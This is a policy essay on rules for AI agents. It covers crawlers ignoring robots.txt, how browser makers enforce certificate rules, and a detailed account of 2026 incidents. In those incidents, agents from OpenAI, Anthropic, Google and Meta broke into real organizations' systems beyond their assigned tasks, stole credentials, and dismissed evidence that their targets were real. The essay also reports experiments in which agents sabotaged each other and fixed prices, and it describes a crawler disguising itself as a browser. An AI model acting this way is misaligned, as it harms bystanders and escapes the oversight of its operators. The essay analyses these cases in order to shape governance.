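Search engines had good reasons to obey site owners who asked them to stay away. They needed a steady supply of pages, and most owners wanted the visitors they sent, so few made that request and obeying meant losing few pages. Owners could also recognize a large crawler by the name it gave and the addresses it used, and block it if it annoyed them. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, regard this kind of detection as the second institution that kept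 order, alongside voluntary obedience. Courts occasionally served as a third. In 2000 a judge ordered Bidder's Edge, an auction comparison site, to stop crawling eBay, where its crawler made up about 1.5 percent of daily traffic.

AI companies sent site owners fewer visitors for each page they crawled than search engines did. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for millions of websites, compared the pages each company crawled in July 2025 with the visitors it sent back. Google crawled about five pages for each visitor, OpenAI about 1,100 and Anthropic about 38,000. These ratios exaggerate the difference somewhat, because visits that begin in a phone app often don't show where they came from. The difference still helps explain why many publishers began telling AI crawlers to keep out. Companies that obeyed had to give up material they wanted.

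TollBit found that the share of AI bots' requests that ignored robots.txt rose from 3.3 percent in the last quarter of 2024 to about 13 percent in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit has a commercial interest in this problem because it helps publishers charge AI companies for access. The share would also rise if publishers forbade more pages and the bots didn't change their behavior, so the figures do not prove that any particular bot became more likely to ignore robots.txt.

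An experiment at Duke University avoids that difficulty, because the researchers controlled the instructions. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim and colleagues changed the robots.txt file on the university's own sites and watched how 130 bots that gave their names responded over 40 days. Bots complied less often with stricter instructions, and crawlers for AI search services rarely read the file. The data cover only one institution's traffic, but they fit the idea that crawlers obeyed mainly when obeying restricted them little.

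Cloudflare ran a more direct test on Perplexity, the AI search company that Amazon sued. Cloudflare's engineers registered new web domains that no search engine had listed, posted a file on each forbidding all crawlers, and then asked Perplexity's service about the contents. The service answered in detail. Cloudflare reported in August 2025 that when sites blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, another crawler came from different addresses and identified itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. In the same test, OpenAI's ChatGPT read the file and stopped. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the disguised traffic for its customers.

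Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for its own, and that an assistant fetching a page for a user isn't a crawler. Google's guidance supports the second argument, telling site owners that fetchers triggered by a user generally ignore robots.txt. Pattison and colleagues go further, arguing that someone entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an agent instead, if the agent identifies itself and its purpose. They also report that most scrapers still respect robots.txt. But Koster's system could not distinguish an agent fetching a page for a user from a crawler copying the whole site, and the companies that benefit from this ambiguity have been the ones interpreting it.

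### How browser makers enforce the certificate rules

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it uses a certificate to check that the site belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities sign these certificates after checking who controls the web address. Each browser maker keeps a list of the authorities it trusts. If it removes an authority from the list, visitors to the sites of that authority's customers see a full-page security warning, so nobody will buy its certificates.

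Certificate authorities and browser makers agree on the basic rules in an industry body called the CA/Browser Forum, but only the browser makers enforce them. They did so against Symantec when it was one of the largest authorities.

In September 2015 Google discovered that a Symantec subsidiary had issued certificates for google.com without Google's permission. Symantec explained that they were for internal tests and dismissed the staff responsible. Google then found more, and Symantec eventually admitted to issuing more than 2,000 test certificates for unregistered domains. Google kept Symantec on its list but required it to enter every new certificate in publicly searchable logs.

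In January 2017 an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, found more improper certificates in those logs. Symantec traced them to a South Korean partner that it had allowed to issue certificates in its name. Google's engineers concluded that Symantec had failed to supervise at least four such partners, and in March they proposed that Chrome gradually stop trusting Symantec's certificates. They estimated that at least 30,000 certificates were in doubt. Symantec called Google's account exaggerated and said that only 127 were faulty.

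Symantec could dispute the number but could not veto the penalty. Google, Mozilla, Symantec and Symantec's customers argued about the timetable on a public mailing list for four months. In August 2017 Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for $950 million and a stake of about 30 percent. Chrome stopped accepting the older Symantec certificates in April 2018 and the rest that October, 21 months after Ayer's report.

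It took that long because the penalty could also hurt the browser makers. Symantec had issued more than 30 percent of valid certificates in 2015. If Chrome had rejected them all at once, its users would have seen warnings across the web, and some would have switched browsers. In October 2018, Mozilla postponed its last step by about two months because more than one percent of the million most popular sites had still not replaced their Symantec certificates.

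Browser makers later found a less disruptive penalty. In early 2024 another authority, Entrust, issued some 26,000 certificates with a technical fault and did not withdraw them within the few days the rules allow. After a series of such incidents and unmet promises to improve, Google announced in June that Chrome would reject any certificate Entrust issued after a date that autumn. Existing certificates remained valid until they expired, so customers had time to move and few sites broke. Mozilla and Apple took similar steps, and in January 2025 Entrust sold its certificate business.

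### A deadline for fixing flaws

Google also runs Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, most of it made by other companies. The team reports each flaw privately and gives the maker 90 days to fix it. After that it publishes the technical details, whether or not a fix exists. Makers never agreed to the deadline and can't opt out of it.

Google's team had its best-known dispute early, in January 2015, when it published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. A Microsoft manager complained that this felt less like principle than a "gotcha" at customers' expense. The following month Google kept its 90-day limit, which also applies to its own products, but added a 14-day grace period for makers with a fix on the way.

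Google published compliance figures in July 2019. Since the grace period began, the team had closed 1,434 cases:

| Result | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Maker fixed it within 90 days | 1,224 | 85.4% |
| Maker fixed it in the grace period | 174 | 12.1% |
| Team published it without a fix | 36 | 2.5% |

Makers also fixed flaws faster, taking about 80 days on average in 2018 and 52 days in 2021, when only one flaw passed its deadline. All these figures come from Google, but outsiders can check many of them because the team normally publishes its reports with their dates. The deadline doesn't explain all of the improvement, because over the same years many software makers began shipping updates automatically and paying outsiders to report flaws.

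### Who could impose a cost

| Rule | Who can penalize a breach | How soon | Price to the enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Accord and Paris Call | Nobody in particular | No known case | Embarrassment, a lost member |
| Charter of Trust clause | The customer | During the contract | Finding another supplier |
| robots.txt, search engines | Site owner | Within hours | Lost visitors |
| robots.txt, AI crawlers | Site owner or Cloudflare | Within hours, if they recognize the crawler | Detection work, and some people blocked by mistake |
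| Certificate rules | Browser makers | Months, or days in an emergency | Warnings that annoy users |
| 90-day deadline | Project Zero | 90 to 104 days | Criticism, and some risk to users |

The rules that held had an enforcer that could act without the rule-breaker's consent and could bear the consequences. Symantec's agreement affected the timetable, but Google would have gone ahead without it. No member of the Tech Accord has that kind of power over the others.

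The speed of the penalty seems to have mattered less. Symantec didn't lose its place for almost two years, but the threat still made it sell, because it had no reason to think that Google would drop the threat. A slow penalty deters a company that plans to be in business in two years, but it does less to limit the damage from a fast-moving agent.

The harm that a penalty does to people other than the offender explains more. Google spread the Symantec penalty over many months to limit the damage to its own users, and it designed the Entrust penalty to hurt almost nobody except Entrust. If a rule gives a gatekeeper no sanction except total exclusion, the gatekeeper will probably hesitate to use it against a large offender.

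### Whether the successes were simply easier

A sceptic could argue, with some justification, that certificates and software flaws are easy matters, like the TCP/IP protocols, and that penalties had little to do with the outcome. A certificate carries a digital signature that identifies its issuer, while an intruder can hide. A software maker wants its flaws fixed eventually, so Project Zero only had to get it to act sooner. Neither rule required anyone to give up something as valuable as espionage is to a state.

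But certificate companies did have incentives to cheat. Checking who controls a web address costs money, and Symantec had given part of that work to partners it did not supervise properly. Withdrawing faulty certificates annoys the customers who paid for them, which is why Entrust put it off. These companies could have kept breaking the rules if nobody had stepped in, whereas a computer that ignores TCP/IP can't communicate over the internet.

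Certificate authorities' failures were not always easy to detect. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued themselves a certificate for Google's sites, which somebody used to spy on people in Iran. The certificate was discovered weeks later, when Chrome warned an Iranian user about it. Google's engineers then designed the public certificate logs, and Google made them compulsory for Symantec in 2016 and for every authority in 2018. The evidence against Symantec existed because Google had required it. Somebody with similar power over the operators of AI agents could require their agents' logs.

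DigiNotar's case also bears on acts that nobody ordered. The company was itself a victim, but browser makers removed it within days because its certificates were no longer safe to trust, and they did not need to prove intent. It was bankrupt within a month. Symantec was likewise held responsible for what its partners had done. A rule on agents could hold an operator responsible for its agent's actions without anyone having to establish what the agent was trying to do.

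The history of robots.txt is harder for the sceptic to explain, because the request in the file stayed the same and the subject was no more difficult in 2025 than in 2005. Search engines mostly honoured the file, but many AI crawlers did not. By then, companies had more to lose by complying, and crawlers were better at evading blocks by passing for human visitors. Other things also changed, including the number of companies running crawlers, so the comparison suggests but does not prove that these two changes reduced compliance.

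Penalties did not deter every certificate authority. Entrust let its own failures accumulate even after seeing Symantec lose its certificate business. But browser makers reliably removed authorities that kept breaking the rules, which protected users even when it did not deter other authorities. Browser makers can do this because a certificate is useless unless browsers accept it. An AI company's agents may depend in a similar way on cloud providers, app stores or payment networks, but an open-weight model running on its operator's own machines depends on far fewer of them.

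## What AI companies' agents have done to other companies

During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all acknowledged that their models had broken into other organizations' computers. No evidence in any of these cases suggests that a person picked the victim. The Hugging Face case is the best documented because both companies published long accounts and two outside research groups studied the agents' records.

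### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has since released, and the other was a research model that it never meant to release. Agents running on both models got into Hugging Face's systems, though the research model did most of the work. OpenAI gave the dates in a technical report on 26 August:

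| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' login credentials in a public dataset |
| 11 | Agents start running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 | Agents gain administrator-level access to several groups of servers |
| 13 | Agents take their last reported actions on Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is responsible |
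| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intruder reached OpenAI's data |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI admits responsibility in public |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, but the exact day is uncertain. The company wrote in a notice on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware, drawing on a *Wall Street Journal* report, wrote that the attack ended two days after Hugging Face detected it. If the agents stopped on Monday 13 July, Hugging Face would have detected them on Saturday 11 July. OpenAI learned of its own part a week after the attack ended, partly because credentials that its agents had stored matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced.

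OpenAI asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the two groups counted about 700 agents in the attack. One agent devised a way to extract private files from the servers, and within hours hundreds of others were using it. Hugging Face counted 17,600 separate actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). Failed attempts did little to set the agents back, because there were so many of them and they shared what worked. The agents went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access on several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

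According to OpenAI's report, the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They copied credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. They also took users' data, including a 731-megabyte private file from a cybersecurity benchmark, and copied some private data into public areas of the site. On the last day they altered a private code repository, but the change never reached the live service.

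Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets that its users download. Fortune quotes an observation that every destructive command the agent sent to the cloud services used a setting that only simulates the action. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the intruder was browsing cybersecurity datasets and not looking for anything a human attacker could sell.

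OpenAI said in July that the models were looking for solutions to the test. METR and Redwood concluded from the agents' written reasoning that the agents could already produce an answer to any task in the test, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Under either explanation, nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face.

A week after its first statement, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on four services besides Hugging Face. They used one account to relay the attack and another for storage, and only read from the other two. They also took over a benchmark application that a customer was running on the cloud provider Modal, though Modal said its own platform was unharmed. A rule that protects only the main target would leave out these bystanders, who had even less to do with OpenAI's test than Hugging Face did.

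There were warnings before the July attack. In May, during unrelated work, OpenAI's agents used login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, once to search for a file and once to create a repository. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the attack. On 27 June, a security tool alerted the company to agents probing its own network during the same test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop. OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The warnings would matter under a duty of due diligence because they bear on what OpenAI could have foreseen before the attack began.

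#### What the companies did next

Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced stolen credentials and hired outside investigators. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. It analysed the attack with an open-weight model after commercial models refused to help. When OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent". It was unclear at the time whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

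OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July and stopped all use of the research model on 25 July. It also put the model's files in restricted storage, gave Hugging Face access to its models without the usual security filters, and contributed to the detailed account that Hugging Face published on 29 July.

The two companies settled the matter on friendly terms, at least in public. They had reason to, since OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face and the two do not compete directly to build the most capable models. If the agents had copied a rival laboratory's unreleased model, that laboratory would probably have been slower to accept that nobody had intended it.

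### The other disclosed intrusions

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search its own records, and more cases came out over the next two months.

| Whose model | When it happened | When the victim heard | Who found it | What people had ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | By early September | Anthropic, in August | An attack on a fictional target |
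| Anthropic, three further cases | April 2026 or later | 27 July for two victims, later for the third | Anthropic, on 24 July | An attack on a fictional target |
| Google, three companies | May 2026 | Unclear; public in September | Unclear | A security test |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | Email sent 10 September | OpenAI, by 12 August | Research into medicine spending |
| Anthropic, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute | Unclear; public on 4 August | Unclear | The institute | A security test |
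| Meta, one company | Unclear; public on 5 August | Unclear | Unclear | A security test |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents that the company found when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. In each, people had told the model to break into a made-up target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They had also told it that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given it access.

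Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in Python's main public repository, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. A third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

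Anthropic had missed some records in its first search, and in August it found a fourth case, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

These cases are hard to classify as either ordered or unasked. People at Anthropic ordered a break-in, but not against the companies that suffered it. A clause that covered only acts an agent "was not instructed to take" might let the operator argue that it had ordered the break-in and that only the target was wrong. A clause on deliberate attacks might not cover these cases either, because nobody intended to harm a real company.

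Establishing what the models believed is no easier. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in a longer assessment in September. It now thought that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company and carried on. Anthropic changed its mind within weeks even though it had the complete transcripts and could rerun the models from any point, and a victim or a judge would have less evidence.

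The behaviour also recurred when Anthropic recreated the circumstances. It gave models a break-in exercise that could only be solved by attacking something outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of attempts, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. These were simulations, and the newer models acted only after stating that they were in one. The rates may therefore not carry over to real systems, but they suggest that the original incident was not a fluke.

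#### One testing company, several laboratories

Anthropic's four cases all arose in tests built by one outside firm, Irregular, which Anthropic named in July. Meta's case also arose in a test by Irregular. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes it to a similar configuration error, and Willison (2026) quotes Meta as saying that its Muse Spark model had "exploited a security vulnerability" in another company.

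Google's case had the same origin. During a test by Irregular in May, Gemini guessed login details for three websites that it took to be part of the exercise, according to *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). It reportedly retrieved no information from them (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Google confirmed the case only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it.

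Most of the cases in the table therefore trace back to one firm's tests, and they look more like one repeated mistake than independent failures at three laboratories. They are not a sound basis for estimating how often agents attack third parties in general. But models from three different companies behaved similarly once they could reach real systems, so the tendency does not seem to be limited to one company's training.

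Irregular's role also makes it harder to decide whom a rule should bind. Irregular neither made the models nor was the victim, and a promise among the laboratories would not cover it. The same difficulty arises in the case where the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model then took a series of unauthorized actions online.

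#### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is different because no one had asked for a break-in. OpenAI's researchers had given an agent an ordinary research task on public spending on medicines. Early on 19 June, the agent tried to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then got into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released to the Australian parliament.

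The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still called the situation "unacceptable" and complained about how long OpenAI had taken to report it and how it had done so (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). He ordered an urgent review and asked for advice on whether to refer the matter to the police.

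His complaint about the delay is understandable. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but OpenAI waited until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, to email an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff did not see the email until the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived, a delay for which the government was partly responsible.

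The victims seldom noticed the intrusions. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic first reached in July had detected the intrusion, and nothing suggests that Services Australia had detected one before OpenAI wrote to it. Hugging Face is the only victim known to have detected an agent during an intrusion, and it runs AI systems that look for intruders. If this pattern is typical, the public record depends heavily on AI companies searching their own logs and choosing to publish what they find. There may well be other cases that no one has looked for.

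### An experiment with conflicting tasks

These incidents mostly involved organizations' websites and servers. There is much less evidence about what happens when one agent interferes with another. Anthropic ran an experiment on this and published it in August 2026 in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*.

In each run, three copies of the same Claude model worked on one shared machine. The researchers told each copy to rewrite the same program in a different programming language from the others, so at most one could succeed. None knew at the start that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and the researchers did 120 runs for each model they tested.

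Each agent was trying to finish a routine job, and nobody had told it to attack anything. But the agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. They locked each other out of the machine, shut down each other's programs and planted malicious code.

The researchers sorted the endings into four kinds: one agent won by force, all but one gave up, all three agreed to a truce, or the conflict was unresolved when time ran out. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended with a win by force or were unresolved. With Mythos 5, a much more capable model, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce. The agents often apologized, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to decide.

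That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because agents running on the Mythos models often locked the others out first and resolved the conflict afterwards. The later resolution would matter little to a company whose service had gone down in the meantime. Anthropic concluded that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action faster.

Some truces also meant that people who had set the tasks did not get what they had asked for. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up their own instructions. If the agents had belonged to three companies, two of the companies would have had their tasks abandoned under an agreement they had never seen.

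In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents ran competing businesses that sold the same goods, each with orders to maximize its own profit. The agents had agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and they still matched each other's prices through a public list when they didn't. A rule that only banned agents from harming each other would not prevent this, because the harm falls on customers.

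All of this evidence comes from one company's models in an artificial setting. The agents in the sabotage experiment had incompatible orders and extensive control over the shared machine. Two rival companies would rarely put their agents in that position, though the agents might compete for the same stock, data or computing time. Anthropic says something it had seen in real use inspired the test, which makes the scenario more plausible but doesn't show how common it is.

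Using copies of one model may also have affected the results. Copies tend to make the same choices, and Anthropic expects real-world agents to vary more. That variation could make a truce harder to reach, because the other side would be less predictable. It could also prevent some failures like this one: in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, Anthropic's agents all defected at the same moment.

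### Deliberate conduct between rivals

No AI company is publicly known to have ordered its agents to break into another AI company's systems or attack its agents. None of the named victims is a rival maker of leading models, but several victims remain unnamed. This is fairly weak evidence that no company has ordered such an attack. The companies took weeks or months to find evidence of intrusions in their own records, and a company that had ordered an attack would have good reason not to disclose it.

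The closest thing to an AI company's agents acting against another company is distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the laboratories had got access through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

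By Anthropic's figures, MiniMax's campaign accounted for more than 13 million exchanges and Moonshot's for more than 3.4 million. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for just over 150,000, about one percent of the total. Most of the requests were for the things Claude was best at, such as writing code and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

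If this is accurate, people at the laboratories must have directed the campaigns. It is hard to see how thousands of coordinated accounts could arise without such direction, although an agent looking for data might access another company's website on its own. Anthropic said it had traced some of the traffic to particular researchers at DeepSeek and to senior staff at Moonshot.

OpenAI made a similar accusation that month, telling the US House of Representatives' committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to Just Security. A second accuser makes the claim against DeepSeek more credible, though both accusers compete with DeepSeek. Anthropic also had a political interest, since it used the announcement of its accusation to argue for limits on advanced chip exports to China.

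None of the three laboratories had responded in public or answered journalists' questions when TechInformed reported on Anthropic's allegations. They could dispute the numbers, or accept them and deny wrongdoing. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic itself calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method that laboratories routinely apply to their own models. It objects to the false accounts, the breach of its terms and competitors' use of its work. A ban on intrusion would probably not cover any of this conduct.

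## Deciding which acts the rule forbids

A rule broad enough to cover everything a rival objects to, including distillation, would also forbid a good deal of ordinary business. Governments had a similar problem in 2013, when their first attempt to restrict the trade in hacking tools also restricted many of the people who defend computers.

### How a control on hacking tools caught the defenders

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that agree on a list of weapons and dual-use goods that companies should need a licence to export. It had 41 members in 2013 and has 42 now, according to its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The group can't bind its members, so each state has to put the agreed list into its own law.

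Britain and France persuaded the Wassenaar group to add hacking software to its export controls in 2013, as Hinck (2018) recounts in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*. The Arab Spring had shown that repressive governments were using Western products to spy on dissidents, including by intercepting their email and webcam pictures.

The definition of "intrusion software" had two conditions. The software had to be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a computer's protections. It also had to either take or change data, or alter the normal path of a program so that the program carried out instructions from outside.

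The group then restricted products for creating, delivering, operating or communicating with such software, and technology for developing it, but not the software itself. Privacy International, a campaign group that had pressed Britain to act, defended this design. Its *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* explained that the controls covered the systems used to send out and direct spyware, not the code that infects a victim's device. In principle, researchers could keep exchanging samples of malicious code.

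Defenders use the same techniques and many of the same products as attackers. *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software...* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014) gives examples. Detours, a Microsoft software library that programmers use to repair security flaws, intercepts a running program and changes what it does. BlackIce, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by altering how Windows ran. A government lawyer might reply that neither product was built to evade detection, but a company would have to rely on that argument before exporting anything.

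An early analysis on Just Security questioned the second layer of the control, using the example of a rootkit, which is software that hides an intruder's presence. Security auditors use rootkits too, and the analysis expressed doubt that an auditor's rootkit really differs from the tool she uses to communicate with it.

These worries became practical in May 2015, when the US Commerce Department proposed putting the control into American law. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), published in the Federal Register, would require a licence for exports to every country except Canada. The department confirmed that the control covered proprietary research on software flaws and penetration-testing products, which companies use to look for weaknesses in their networks. The department would normally refuse a licence for anything able to exploit a flaw that the software's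 maker did not know about.

The department received almost 300 comments, some of them from critics such as the security companies Symantec and FireEye. According to Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States*, some described a researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's software and has to hold back because of the licence rule. Even showing the flaw to a foreign colleague might have required a licence.

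The United States shelved its proposal and asked the other members to narrow the text. They refused in 2016 and agreed in December 2017. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) sets out three main changes:

- The control covers products for "command and control" of intrusion software, and no longer everything that operates or communicates with it.
- Technology that people exchange to report a flaw or respond to an incident is exempt.
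- Software that only delivers basic updates is exempt, if the system's owner or administrator has authorized them.

The members did not rewrite the definition itself. Bill Wright of Symantec told CyberScoop that its "vast over-breadth" was still the basic problem.

The revised control took effect in the United States in January 2022, eight years after the original agreement. American officials added an exception that lets companies export these products to most destinations without a licence. A company loses the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the product on a system without the owner's authorization. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected only about 170 extra licence applications a year.

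American officials were partly to blame for the trouble. Hinck notes that the 2015 proposal went further than the group's text, partly by withdrawing existing exemptions for commercially available software. According to an opinion article in The Hill, every other member had already adopted the control. But the members eventually agreed to change the wording, which suggests that the text was also flawed. The control doesn't seem to have stopped the trade it was meant to stop either, since there were continued reports of European companies selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators.

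### The exception for spies

States could have adopted a simpler rule against breaking into each other's computers at all, but they never did because many of them want to spy. The UN norms forbid some kinds of damage, and the US-China pledge forbade theft for commercial advantage. Neither prohibits an intelligence service from breaking into a foreign ministry to read its email, and international law has no general ban on spying in peacetime.

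In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers had taken the personal records of more than 21 million people from its personnel office. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, named China as the leading suspect and said the United States would have done the same given the chance.

The gap weakens the other rules, because spying and sabotage begin with the same kind of break-in. A power company that finds an intruder mapping its network cannot tell whether the intruder wants information or is preparing to cut off the electricity.

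AI companies do not start with this gap. In most countries it is a crime for a company to break into a competitor's computers, whatever information it is after, and no AI company could openly ask for the right to do so. A drafter could still create the gap by accident. If the rule exempted "security research" or "competitive analysis" without requiring the computer owner's consent, a company could describe almost any intrusion as one or the other.

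### When the same act is routine or hostile

Much of what AI companies' agents do on networks is harmless in one setting and hostile in another.

| Act | Routine | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning a network | A researcher counts how many servers run outdated software | An agent looks for a way in |
| Testing for flaws | A bank hires a company to attack its systems | The same attack without the bank's agreement |
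| Opening accounts | An assistant signs its user up for a service | An agent opens thousands under false names to get around a ban |
| Querying a rival's model | A customer compares two models before buying | A competitor collects millions of answers to train its own |

The same commands can appear in both columns. Volume sometimes helps tell the two apart, since nobody needs 16 million answers to choose a supplier, but the reseller Anthropic described had mixed its distillation traffic with other customers' requests.

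Hugging Face ran into this problem when it tried to use commercial models to analyze the July break-in. The models' safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", so they blocked the requests, which contained large numbers of real attack commands. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving the company.

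The safeguards were applied to the text of the request, which was the same whoever sent it. They hindered the victim but did not stop the agents, which were not bound by any usage policy as far as Hugging Face could tell at the time. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack, but did not conclude that providers should drop their safeguards. A provider could also give known investigators wider access, as OpenAI later did for Hugging Face, but it would have to know who is asking and whose systems are involved.

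### Hacking with a government's approval

On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum creating a programme in which private companies hack foreign criminals on behalf of the US government. Before that, according to Crowell's *License to Hack*, two federal statutes had drawn "a hard line" against offensive operations by companies.

The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) allows companies to carry out two kinds of operation. In a surveillance operation, a company secretly collects information from a system it is not authorized to access. In an effects operation, it manipulates, disrupts or destroys systems or data. Officials from the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security run the programme, and a company needs their written approval before each operation. They may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously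 injure people, or to count as a use of force under international law. They can also require a company to put up at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract.

If an operation goes beyond what officials approved, for instance by reaching a computer in the United States, the company has to stop and notify the government immediately. The published text does not require anyone to tell the computer's owner.

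The programme may not have started yet. *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* (Clarke, Daskal and Kelleher, 2026) pointed out that key details were missing. In mid-October the government was still choosing the programme's leaders and had not decided how to pay or protect the companies, according to *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

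Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* observes that nothing in the memorandum rules out the use of AI agents. The article also cites reports from June that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency use its Mythos model for offensive operations. If those reports are right, at least one likely signatory was already helping a government do what a flat ban on intrusion would forbid.

A flat ban would force American companies to choose between the rule and the programme, and some would probably refuse to sign. An exception for any government-approved operation would be worse, because every government could use it. Beijing could approve a Chinese company's operation as easily as Washington could approve an American company's.

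The memorandum's definition of a target adds to the risk. It covers any foreign group that commits "cyber-enabled crime" against Americans or American interests, and officials are to assume that a group is independent of its government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. A foreign laboratory that had used fraudulent accounts to copy an American model might fit that definition, although the programme is for fighting criminal gangs and treating an AI company as one would be a stretch.

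A narrower exception could work, covering only operations that a government had approved in writing beforehand and that were not against another signatory. American companies could meet the first condition, because the memorandum already requires written approval. The victim might not be able to check whether an operation had been approved, since part of the programme's procedure is in a classified annex.

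### Drafting by tool, by intent or by permission

The Wassenaar members wrote their control around tools. An advantage is that officials can examine a product before anybody misuses it, without having to work out the user's intent. This approach suits agents badly because the tool is a general-purpose model. A model that is good at finding and fixing flaws in its owner's software can find flaws in other people's, so a ban on agents capable of hacking would cover many of the best programming assistants. The Wassenaar list also changes only once a year, and only if every member agrees.

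A rule could instead forbid access for a hostile purpose, such as stealing a rival's secrets. This matches most people's idea of what is wrong with hacking and leaves honest researchers alone. But the US-China pledge depended on purpose, and the two governments disagreed about which purposes it ruled out. When an agent gains access, there may be no human purpose behind it. OpenAI's researchers did not want anyone to break into Hugging Face, and Anthropic changed its explanation of its own models' behaviour within weeks. A rule about intent would also give companies a reason not to ask how their agents get results.

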